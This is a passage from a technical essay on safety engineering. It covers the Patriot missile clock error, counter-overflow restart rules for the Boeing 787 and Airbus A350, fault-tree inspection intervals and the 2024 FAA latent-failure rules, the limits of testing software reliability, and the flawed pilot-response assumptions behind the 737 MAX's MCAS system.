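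Skeel's answer is that the computer did not convert both times in the same way. Programmers had modified the software, which was about 20 years old, several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles. One modification added a more accurate routine for converting clock time. The program needed this routine in about half a dozen places, but the programmers did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore sometimes subtracted an inaccurate earlier time t₁ from an accurate later time t₂:

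t₂ − (1 − 2⁻²⁰) t₁ = (t₂ − t₁) + 2⁻²⁰ t₁.

The last term is the error, and it grows with the time since start-up. After 100 hours it is 0.34 seconds.

Skeel attributes this account only to "further inquiries", and the GAO does not mention it, although its staff examined some of the machine instructions involved. The Israeli data give him some support, because consistent rounding could not have moved the gate noticeably after eight hours. Something must have stopped the errors from cancelling, and an incomplete update would explain it. If that is what happened, the older software had no such time limit, because its clock error, though larger, was the same everywhere.

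### A warning without a number

The Patriot's designers expected it to move often to avoid detection and to operate for only a few hours in one place. In the Gulf War, the Army generally kept Patriot batteries in permanent positions to defend cities, bases and ports.

The Patriot Project Office received the Israeli data on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed that other users did not run the system for 8 hours or more at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. They did not use the data to work out how long a battery could safely run, although the calculation was simple (8 hours × 50/20 = 20 hours).

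On 21 February the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without specifying how long, and said a software change was on its way. Officials told the GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets, so they saw no need for more detail. The battery at Dhahran must have begun its final run by about the day of the warning. The corrected software arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack.

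Restarting the system every ten hours would have kept the shift below about 25 per cent. Each restart took 60 to 90 seconds, so this would have used at most 0.25 per cent of the battery's operating time. American crews had little chance of discovering the limit, because the Patriot had no built-in data recorder and US commanders did not use portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, which is how the US Army learned of the problem.

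A restart would have let the battery track the Scud, but the Patriot missiles might still have missed. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether they could hit Scuds at all.

### Time limits in airliners

Civil regulators have dealt with similar limits by issuing airworthiness directives. A directive is an order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, and it is illegal to operate an affected aircraft without complying.

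The FAA published an airworthiness directive for the Boeing 787 in the Federal Register (2015). Boeing had found in a laboratory test that a software counter in the aircraft's generator control units overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into a failsafe mode. Four of these units manage the generators on the engines. If all four had been powered on at the same time, they would enter failsafe mode at the same time, so redundancy would not help, as on Ariane 501. The aircraft would then lose all alternating current, possibly in flight, and the FAA warned that this could lead to a loss of control.

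The number of days suggests a cause. A signed 32-bit counter overflows at 2³¹, and if it counts hundredths of a second, this happens after

2³¹ × 0.01 s = 21,474,836 s ≈ 248.6 days.

The FAA confirms that a counter overflows but does not give its size or the length of its tick, so the explanation is an inference, though very likely right. Engineers who know about such a counter can test the overflow without waiting eight months by starting the counter just below its maximum.

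The FAA next warned, in *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016), that the 787's three flight control modules might all reset simultaneously after 22 days of continuous power. The control surfaces might then briefly not respond to the pilots. The FAA does not state a cause. A signed 32-bit counter of milliseconds would overflow after 24.9 days, too late to explain a reset at 22 days.

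On the Airbus A350, the problem appeared in service. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129* (2017) reports that some avionics systems lost communication with the aircraft's network, and that analysis showed this could happen after 149 hours of continuous power. The effects ranged from loss of redundancy to complete loss of a function. EASA refers to an internal timer but gives no details. An unsigned 32-bit counter with 8,000 ticks per second would overflow after 149.1 hours, but this is weaker evidence than in the generator case. Other combinations of counter size and tick length would match many different periods, and EASA does not mention an overflow.

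EASA applied the same limit to the A380 in October 2017. According to EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0209R1* (2019), the reason was a series of events on "an Airbus aeroplane", presumably the A350.

In March 2020 the FAA issued another directive for the 787, on its common core system, which runs many of the aircraft's functions. After 51 days of continuous power, the system may stop checking whether network data are out of date. The FAA said that if a network switch then also fails, both pilots could see misleading airspeed, altitude or attitude readings without any warning.

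| System | Possible failure after | Maximum time between restarts | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 787 generator control units | 248 days | 120 days | Boeing laboratory test |
| 787 flight control modules | 22 days | 21 days | Reports to the FAA |
| A350 network equipment | 149 hours | 149 hours | Failures in service |
| A380 network equipment | 149 hours | 149 hours | Failures on an Airbus aircraft |
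| 787 common core system | 51 days | Set by a Boeing bulletin | Report from Boeing |

Airlines could plausibly reach the shorter limits. Corfield writes in *Boeing 787s must be turned off and on every 51 days* that airliners usually stay powered for weeks because ground crews plug in external power overnight. Eight months of continuous power is rare, according to a FlightGlobal report copied in the forum thread *Boeing 787 integer overflow bug*. This may explain why a laboratory found the 248-day limit, while airlines ran into the 149-hour one.

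### From restart rule to software fix

Each directive addressed a hidden time horizon by adding a maintenance task. For the 787's generators, airlines had to switch off the aircraft's electrical power within 7 days of the directive taking effect, and then at least every 120 days. The FAA estimated that each shutdown took one hour of work and cost $85.

The safety margin in the restart interval varies widely. An airline that missed one 120-day restart but did the next on time would have reached only 240 days, still short of the failure time. The margin for the flight control modules is one day. The A350 rule has no stated margin, since the maximum interval equals the time after which the failure may occur.

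Regulators treated the restarts as a temporary measure until new software was ready. In a 2018 directive, the FAA gave airlines 12 months to install new software in all six generator control units of each affected 787, which ended the 120-day rule for that aircraft. For the flight control modules, Boeing recommended installing new software within 12 months. The FAA proposed shortening this to 6 months in January 2020 and issued a directive making the installation compulsory in October 2020. Airbus also developed new software for the A350, but EASA made it optional in *Airworthiness Directive 2017-0129R1*, which took effect in July 2019, so an airline could keep the old version and continue restarting its aircraft.

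The directives do not explain how the new software works, but engineers have two standard ways to fix a counter that overflows. One is to use a larger counter, which postpones the overflow. A signed 64-bit counter of hundredths of a second would last almost 3 billion years. The other is to let the counter return to zero and use only the differences between readings. Suppose a counter runs from 0 to 255 before returning to zero. If one event occurs at 250 and the next at 4, the difference is −246, and adding 256 gives the correct number of ticks, 10. This works however long the computer runs, provided the two events are less than 256 ticks apart.

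### Checking compliance

Nobody could have audited compliance with the Patriot warning, because it gave no numerical limit on running time. The 120-day and 21-day rules are set in calendar days, so an inspector needs only the dates of successive restarts in the maintenance log to check compliance, as with periodic inspections of hardware.

The A350 rule is harder to check because it counts hours of continuous power. An inspector needs to know when the power came on and how a separate Airbus notice defines "continuous power-up". An airline could avoid both problems by restarting each aircraft every six days (144 hours).

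For the 787's common core system, the directive relies on a Boeing bulletin to set the limit on continuous running time. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2020), sent to foreign authorities, gives the limit as "51 days (1,000 hours)". But 1,000 hours is less than 42 days, so an inspector with only this notice could not tell which figure to apply.

A logged restart may also have missed the computer that needed resetting. The FAA's 2016 directive let airlines restart only the three flight control modules instead of the whole aircraft, which satisfied the 21-day rule but could leave the common core system running. This is probably why the FAA told foreign authorities in March 2020 that no rule required a complete power-down of the 787 within 51 days, even though the 21-day rule was still in force.

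The public documents contain little information about compliance. When the FAA estimated the cost of its October 2020 directive, it wrote that all affected aircraft "should already be in compliance" with the earlier rules, because the deadlines had passed. That assumption is reasonable for a cost estimate, but it is not evidence from inspections. Outsiders also cannot check the time limits without knowing the size and tick length of any counter involved.

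Restart rules can also hide other faults. An airline that switched off its 787s completely every 21 days would never have reached the 51-day or 248-day limits, even if nobody had known about them. New software that ends a restart rule also removes this accidental protection, so the manufacturer should first check the aircraft's other systems for longer limits.

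## Failure probabilities and the interval between inspections

The restart rules for the Boeing 787 and Airbus A350 dealt with computers that fail after a predictable time. Most hardware fails at random. A valve, sensor or backup system may fail without anyone noticing, so the longer an aircraft flies between inspections, the more likely it is to have a hidden failure. Before certification, manufacturers therefore calculate the maximum interval between inspections.

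Random failures enlarge the set P in the safety claim, because an aircraft with a dead sensor or a jammed valve is a different plant. No design is safe with every combination of broken parts. Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations determines which combinations the manufacturer of a large airliner may treat as too unlikely to matter.

### Severity classes and the one-in-a-billion limit

Engineers list the possible failure conditions, such as loss of all pitch control, and classify each by its worst effect. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition must be. Section 25.1309 states these limits in words, and the FAA's circular on it adds numbers.

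| Class | Worst effect | How rare it must be | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | May happen to every aircraft | About 10⁻³ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | May happen several times across many aircraft | About 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to do their job, a few people may die | May happen a few times in the life of the whole fleet | About 10⁻⁷ or less |
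| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Not expected in the life of the whole fleet | About 10⁻⁹ or less |

In addition, no single failure, however unlikely, may cause a catastrophic condition. The FAA accidentally dropped this requirement from its rules in 1970, but industry kept following it. The FAA restored the requirement in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of the rules.

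The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British authorities estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. Because adding up the probabilities of every catastrophic condition proved impractical, the authorities assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 such conditions and allowed each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

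Rushby gives another derivation. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10⁷ hours. A condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour then has a 1 per cent chance of ever occurring in that fleet. But with 100 such conditions, the expected number of catastrophes is 10⁷ × 100 × 10⁻⁹ = 1. Production runs now reach the thousands, and the same arithmetic gives 50 expected catastrophes for a fleet of 5,000 aircraft. Real airliners do much better, so they must have fewer catastrophic conditions than the calculation assumes, or rarer ones. The FAA writes that numbers such as 10⁻⁹ are not accident-rate goals. It has kept them because manufacturers who use them, together with fail-safe design and engineering judgement, still achieve acceptable safety.

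### Exposure time in a fault tree

SAE's ARP4761 describes how to calculate the probability of a failure condition with a fault tree. The engineer puts the condition at the top and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the condition, their probabilities add, at least approximately. If several failures must all be present, their probabilities multiply, provided they are independent.

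Each part at the bottom of the tree has a failure rate λ and an exposure time T. The chance that a part has failed is 1 − e^(−λT), which is close to λT when λT is small. Exposure time is the period between one confirmation that the part works and the next. PTC's *SAE Fault Tree Calculations*, a help page for reliability software, gives the average flight duration as the exposure time for a part that works at the start of a flight and stays in use throughout. For a latent failure, which nobody detects when it occurs, the exposure time depends on the interval between maintenance checks. Exposure time is therefore a time horizon for one part, and each successful check restarts it.

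Suppose that an actuator develops a dangerous fault at a rate of a = 10⁻⁵ per hour. A monitor normally detects the fault and switches the actuator off, so the result is catastrophic only if the monitor has already failed. The monitor fails silently at a rate of m = 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics test it every τ hours. At t hours after a test, the chance that the monitor has failed is about mt, so the risk per flight hour is

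r(t) = a m t.

The risk rises in a straight line from zero just after one test to amτ just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

average risk = a m τ / 2.

| Interval between tests | Average risk per flight hour | Risk per hour on the last flight before a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 600 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 200 hours | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
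| 100 hours | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

A test every 200 hours brings the average to 10⁻⁹. The FAA might also accept 600 hours, because its circular allows a factor of three in deciding whether a result is "on the order of" 10⁻⁹.

The circular calculates the probability of the hidden failure in two ways. Its general method averages the probability over every flight in the period, which gives the middle column. Its sample fault tree multiplies the failure rate by the full interval, which gives the right-hand column and would require a test every 100 hours. The definition of the average changed late in drafting. According to MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, the FAA's 2022 draft and EASA's guidance had both used a formula that accounted for every scheduled inspection and repair.

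An average also doesn't show how unevenly the risk is spread across flights. With tests every 200 hours, about one flight in 10,000 takes off with a failed monitor. On that flight the risk is 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the limit, and nobody on board knows. The risk from this combination is close to zero on all the other flights.

The calculation assumes that hardware failures are independent and occur at constant rates. If one power supply feeds both the actuator and the monitor, a single fault could disable the monitor and disturb the actuator, and multiplying the two rates would give far too low a figure. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The assumption of constant rates excludes early failures of new parts and wear in old ones. It also excludes software running-time limits, because a counter that overflows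 after 248 days fails at a fixed running time, not at random.

### The 2024 limits on hidden failures

Until 2024, the FAA's rules limited only the average probability of failure, so the agency could certify an aircraft that might fly for a long time with a hidden failure, one further failure away from a catastrophe. The revised rules, which took effect on 26 September 2024, cover "significant latent failures", which are hidden failures that would lead to a hazardous or catastrophic condition in combination with other failures or events. Manufacturers must eliminate these failures where practical and otherwise minimise the time they can stay hidden. Neither requirement applies if the system would meet the probability limits even with the hidden failure already present.

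The rules are stricter when two failures are enough to cause a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding more fault tolerance is impractical. Once the hidden failure has occurred, the remaining risk of catastrophe must be no more than about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The probability of the hidden failure may not exceed 1 in 1,000.

If the monitor in the example is tested every 1,000 hours, the design just meets both numerical limits. The actuator's failure rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the chance that the monitor has failed reaches 1 in 1,000 at the end of the interval. But the average risk is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, so the design still fails the older requirement, which remains in force.

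The FAA's sample fault tree contains the opposite case. An active failure at 10⁻⁷ per hour combines with a hidden one at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which mechanics look for every 1,000 hours. The combined risk is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is below 10⁻⁹, but the probability of the hidden failure reaches 4 in 1,000. The manufacturer would therefore have to shorten the interval to 250 hours or change the design.

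A design change can remove the problem. The FAA attributes the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004 to a hidden failure combined with one other failure. After the crash, the agency ordered a third lock for the thrust reverser system, so that a catastrophe would require three failures instead of two.

The FAA originally proposed the 1-in-1,000 limit for every significant latent failure. The avionics maker Garmin objected that the limit would apply even where it took three, four or five failures at once to cause a catastrophe, and regulators elsewhere wanted the text to match EASA's. The FAA moved the general limit into its circular as one acceptable way to comply. EASA had adopted similar requirements in January 2020, so the FAA expected almost no extra cost for manufacturers that already sold aircraft in Europe.

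The FAA prefers automatic tests to long inspection intervals. If the monitor in the example tested itself every 10 hours, the average risk would be 5 × 10⁻¹¹. But many such tests run when a computer starts up, and airliners can stay powered for weeks. An engineer who enters one flight as the exposure time for a start-up test assumes that somebody restarts the computer before every flight.

### How an interval becomes mandatory

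The 200-hour figure is valid only if airlines test the monitor every 200 hours. Certification maintenance requirements make such tests compulsory. The FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements*, an undated draft circular written for the 2024 rules, describes how a number in a fault tree becomes one of these requirements.

The engineers who assess the system's safety propose a maintenance task for each significant latent failure, unless an automatic test or a routine crew check would reveal it. They may also propose tasks to catch parts that are wearing out. The manufacturer and the FAA then decide how to handle each proposed task, sometimes with advice from a committee. If the ordinary maintenance programme already includes a task with the same purpose and an equal or shorter interval, that may be enough. Otherwise the proposed task becomes a certification maintenance requirement, with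 an interval in flight hours, flights or calendar time. The manufacturer lists it among the airworthiness limitations in the aircraft's maintenance instructions.

Manufacturers had followed this process for years as industry practice under the FAA's *Certification Maintenance Requirements* (2011). The 2024 rules made it mandatory to establish these tasks where necessary and to list them as limitations. The draft circular is meant to replace the 2011 circular, which the FAA still listed as active in April 2026. CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations still included the requirement to list the tasks in September 2026.

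Failure rates are estimates, so the FAA allows minor adjustments to the intervals and, in exceptional cases, short extensions. This is reasonable in the example, where extending the interval from 200 hours to 220 raises the average risk by 10 per cent, probably less than the error in the failure rates. Missing a test altogether matters more, because the monitor then goes 400 hours without a check and the risk on the last flight is 4 × 10⁻⁹, four times the intended average.

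The fault tree contains no probability for a missed or botched test. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify maintenance errors, so manufacturers may assume that mechanics carry out reasonable tasks correctly. Manufacturers must still consider the effects of foreseeable mistakes. The draft circular also assumes that mechanics fully repair any fault they find before the aircraft flies again.

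### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

On 31 January 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. According to the FAA's summary of findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the aircraft lost pitch control when its jackscrew assembly failed in flight. A jackscrew is a threaded rod that tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to keep the aircraft's nose at the right angle. Insufficient lubrication had made a critical part wear too fast.

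A constant failure rate cannot represent this kind of failure, because the chance of failure rises as the part wears. Inspections can still catch the wear, but only if it is slow enough. If a well-greased thread lasts 20,000 hours and mechanics measure it every 5,000, they have three chances to notice the wear before the thread fails. If a lack of grease makes the thread wear ten times as fast, it fails after 2,000 hours, possibly before anyone has measured it.

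The safe interval between inspections therefore depends on lubrication, but different processes may set the inspection and greasing intervals. The FAA's draft circular reserves certification maintenance requirements for tasks such as measuring wear, and leaves greasing to the ordinary maintenance programme. Anyone who extends the greasing interval needs to check whether the inspection interval relied on it.

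After the accident, the NTSB recommended that the FAA revise its rules so that manufacturers fully address wear and, as far as possible, prevent it from causing a catastrophe. The FAA says its 2024 rule on mandatory maintenance tasks and new guidance on assessing wear are part of its response.

### Why software has no failure rate

A fault tree needs a failure rate for every part, but software fails when its inputs trigger a mistake that was there from the start, not through wear or random breakage. The FAA calls such mistakes errors and distinguishes them from failures, although an error can cause a failure. Software developers therefore work to assurance levels A to E instead of a failure rate. The car standard ISO 26262 also sets numerical failure targets only for hardware.

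In principle, engineers could measure a failure rate by testing. If software fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it survives t hours of testing is e^(−λt). To be 95 per cent confident that λ is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the testers need a test so long that software with exactly that rate would survive it only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 × 10⁹ hours.

The required testing time is about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 342 years without a single failure. One year of such testing would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

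Ricky Butler and George Finelli, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, made the case against demonstrating such low rates by testing in 1993. A Bayesian calculation leads to a similar conclusion. If a tester begins by treating every value of λ as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure the chance of surviving another t hours is

∫ t e^(−λt) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2,

where the integral runs over all λ from zero upwards. A thousand hours of successful testing therefore gives only even odds for the next thousand. These calculations also assume that the test inputs occur as often as they would in service. Ariane 4's flights were poor evidence for Ariane 5 because the inputs changed.

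One option is to use two programs written by separate teams. If each failed independently at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, both would fail in the same hour only once in 10¹⁰ hours. But teams working from the same faulty requirements may make the same mistake, and testing whether joint failures are this rare would take even longer than testing one program to 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Airline service would take too long to supply the missing hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to accumulate 3 × 10⁹ hours, and any change to the software would weaken the evidence already collected. The service record includes no crashes, but Rushby points to one accident with serious injuries and several incidents that involved software with far fewer than 10⁹ hours of use. He infers that the overall failure rate of recent flight software may be about 10⁻⁷ per hour, or worse.

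Rushby's answer, described in the first section, is to estimate the probability that the software is perfect instead of its failure rate. He compares this with nuclear protection systems, which act only when a reactor needs to shut down. Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and ask for tests showing that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 demands without a failure would show this with 95 per cent confidence. If regulators accepted that careful development left at most a 10 per cent chance of imperfection, a limit of 1 in 100 would be enough, and the number of tests would fall to about 300. Aircraft software has to meet a much lower limit and runs continuously, so the same approach depends far more on careful development.

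A simple monitor can reduce the reliability that testing must demonstrate for the main software. It checks whether the software's behaviour violates a safety requirement and, if so, makes other systems ignore the software's output. Rushby cites a result that the main system's failure rate can then be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Testing 100 copies at once could show a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour in about four months. If the chance that the monitor is imperfect is 1 in 10,000, the combined failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The monitor has to be simple enough for the 1 in 10,000 estimate to be credible, and the aircraft must remain safe when the monitor wrongly shuts down a working system.

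## Boeing 737 MAX: assumptions about how pilots respond

Aircraft safety calculations often rely on the pilots to deal with a failure. They include the probability that a part will break but not the probability that the pilots will respond wrongly, because manufacturers may assume that trained pilots respond correctly. Boeing relied on this assumption when it designed MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), software on the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, MCAS acted on false sensor readings, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

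A pilot who flies by hand is part of the closed loop. MCAS moves the tail, the pilot feels the change and corrects it, and the correction affects what MCAS does next. Each member of the set P in the safety claim therefore has to include a way the pilots might behave, as in studies of pilot-induced oscillation.

### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that the engines tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on the first crash, gives two reasons for adding MCAS. The aircraft had to meet a rule on control forces near a stall and handle enough like the older 737 that pilots would not need simulator training.

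MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, which pilots normally adjust to trim the aircraft so that it holds its path without force on the control column. MCAS worked only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second to lower the nose. The pilot could stop or reverse this with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the measured angle was still too high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS started again.

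The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors and two flight control computers. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and it used only the sensor on its own side, so one false reading could trigger MCAS. Boeing also had to disable a safeguard. Pulling back on the column normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but this did not work while MCAS was active.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed MCAS near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, decreasing to 0.65 degrees at high speed. The stabiliser could move at most 4.2 degrees nose-down.

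With the flaps retracted, the pilot's switches moved the stabiliser at about 0.2 degrees per second, slower than MCAS did. The table uses both rates to compare the two limits.

| | Limit of 0.6° | Limit of 2.5° |
|---|---|---|
| Time MCAS needs to reach the limit | 2.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Time the pilot needs to reverse it | 3.0 s | 12.5 s |
| Movement remaining after the pilot trims for up to 5 s | None | 1.5° |

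Suppose the pilot trims for 5 seconds after every activation. Under the old limit, the aircraft is back in trim each time. Under the new one, it is 1.5 degrees out of trim after the first cycle and 3.0 degrees after the second. The third activation takes the stabiliser to its 4.2-degree stop, about 43 seconds after the first one began. In general, if MCAS adds A degrees each time and the pilot removes a smaller amount r, the error after n cycles is

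n(A − r).

The partial corrections also let MCAS activate again, because using the switches reset it. A pilot who never used them would have faced only one activation.

### Boeing's safety argument

Boeing classified an unintended activation in the normal flight envelope as "major", one class below hazardous. With this rating, Boeing did not need a fault tree for the failure and could rely on a single sensor. The rating depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. The table lists the main assumptions, including one that Boeing's tests only implied.

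| Premise | What it concerns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots notice the moving trim wheel, the force on the column or the change in flight path | Model | They noticed the force, but not always its cause |
| They respond within about 4 seconds | Model | They pulled the column quickly but trimmed later |
| They trim until the force is gone | Model | Several corrections were too small |
| If the movement continues, they treat it as a runaway stabiliser and switch off the electric trim | Model | One of three crews never did |
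| No other warnings distract them (implied) | Model | A false reading set off several warnings |
| Repeated activations are no worse than one | Period analysed | MCAS activated more than 20 times on one flight |

The 4 seconds consisted of 1 second to recognise a failure and 3 to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing considered easy to overcome. These figures came from FAA guidance telling test pilots how long to wait before responding to a simulated fault. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, found no studies supporting the guidance (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019). It traced the 3 seconds back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. It also cited a NASA study in which airline pilots took much longer, even when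 they expected the event.

Boeing's engineers and test pilots considered repeated activations and concluded that several would be no worse than one, because the pilot would restore trim after each. This resembles the invariant argument in the first section. If the aircraft is in trim whenever MCAS starts, an analysis of one activation covers any number of them. But the invariant holds only if the pilot fully restores trim every time, so Boeing's mistaken assumption about pilots also invalidated its conclusion about repeated activations.

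Boeing tested its assumptions with pilots in a simulator. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that Boeing made the stabiliser move as MCAS would have moved it, but did not simulate the sensor failure that would have triggered the movement. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and felt the column force, but did not get the stall warning or the airspeed and altitude alerts that a false angle-of-attack reading would also have caused.

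It is less clear how Boeing tested the higher limit. KNKT first reports that pilots tried the full low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor, but later states that Boeing never simulated 2.5 degrees. The NTSB's account agrees with the first statement. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case, and the high-speed limit had hardly changed. This reasoning was reasonable for a single activation, but the higher limit made it much easier for errors to accumulate.

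### Would a higher rating have required two sensors?

KNKT argues that if Boeing had rated the failure as more severe than major, it should have avoided relying on a single sensor. The figures in KNKT's report are not conclusive for a hazardous rating, which has a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. KNKT's estimate of one sensor failure per million hours, based on a single failure in the MAX fleet, exceeds that limit. But Boeing had recorded 25 stall-warning activations, mostly caused by angle-of-attack failures, in over 240 million flight hours of 737s. That is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, and only about half of these failures would have been on the side MCAS was using. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a single sensor, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

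Boeing applied the hazardous rating in the outer part of the flight envelope, which aircraft rarely enter. It assumed a 10⁻³ probability of being there and multiplied it by the probability of an MCAS failure, so a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ would be enough to reach the 10⁻⁷ target. The JATR panel objected that the 10⁻³ figure came from guidance on choosing flight tests and was not meant for this purpose. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a false sensor reading makes the crew's job harder in ordinary flight.

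### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air MAX. The replacement read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair company in Florida had miscalibrated it. On the next flight, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran until landing. The captain's airspeed and altitude displays were also wrong.

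MCAS activated 12 times before the captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim. By then 3 minutes and 40 seconds had passed. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, had warned him that the aircraft was diving. The captain continued to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand with a wheel. He reported the airspeed and altitude problems but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches.

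The next morning the same aircraft took off as Lion Air Flight 610 with a different crew. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled back on the column in less than 2 seconds, well within Boeing's assumed response time. But he did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for 10 seconds. He kept control through many more activations, then handed over to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too small. The force on the column reached 103 pounds, above the 75 pounds the rules allow for short periods. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

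The crew never identified the fault as a runaway stabiliser. KNKT points out that it did not look like one, since a runaway stabiliser moves continuously. MCAS, however, stopped when the pilots trimmed and stayed off for five seconds afterwards. The stick shaker may also have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the crew had no description of the system to help them explain what they saw.

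In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add details of this failure to the flight manual and to stress the use of the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 suddenly showed an angle of 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right one. The captain partly countered the first MCAS activation and fully countered the second, but some of the nose-down trim from the first remained. The crew then used the cutout switches.

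The cutout switches stopped MCAS but also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The hand-operated trim wheel becomes harder to turn as speed and the trim error increase, and the crew could not make it work. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the electric trim back on. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the nose dropped. All 157 people on board died. Using the cutout switches was the right response to a runaway stabiliser, but it worked best if the pilots first used the electric trim to remove the error.

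### What ARP4754A asked for

Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, then the current edition of SAE's guidelines for developing aircraft systems. The guidelines call for developers to state their assumptions, pass them to the people who rely on them, justify them with supporting data and validate them. For MCAS, that should have meant finding evidence that ordinary airline pilots would trim fully and promptly while dealing with a stall warning.

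The JATR panel found that Boeing kept requirements in a database but recorded assumptions separately, in internal documents called coordination sheets. Readers of the database therefore couldn't directly see which assumptions a requirement depended on. Boeing also had no obvious process for checking whether those assumptions still held as the design changed. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment without the coordination sheets.

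Boeing applied the guidelines only to the parts of the aircraft that it had changed, so it did not apply them to the angle-of-attack sensors, which were the same as on the previous 737. On the older aircraft, a false reading from a sensor could cause misleading displays and a false stall warning. On the MAX, it could also cause MCAS to move the stabiliser. As on Ariane 501, a reused component became dangerous in a new system. The panel recommended that manufacturers examine both the systems that a change affects and the systems that can affect the changed part.

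Boeing missed the problem in another analysis because it concentrated on the worst case. It had studied the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor combined with a false reading from the other. Boeing already considered this combination catastrophic but extremely unlikely, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. The analysis did not cover a false reading from one sensor alone, which was much more likely and which MCAS made far more dangerous. Boeing did not fully assess what the crew would face in that case.

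Boeing's safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which applied only to high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed function, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E, but the panel found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing's engineers had not considered MCAS novel, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker based on the 767.

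### Who knew about the higher limit

The FAA lets manufacturers' employees make some certification decisions on its behalf through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA initially retained approval of MCAS safety documents but later delegated it to Boeing.

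Some FAA staff knew about the change. According to KNKT, Boeing briefed the agency's flight test staff on the 2.5-degree limit before the certification flights and included MCAS's wider role in an updated system description. But Boeing did not add the new analysis to the stabiliser safety assessment, so the FAA's flight control specialists may not have known. The JATR panel describes the information as fragmented among disconnected groups. The panel thought the FAA would probably have demanded a closer examination if its technical staff had fully understood MCAS.

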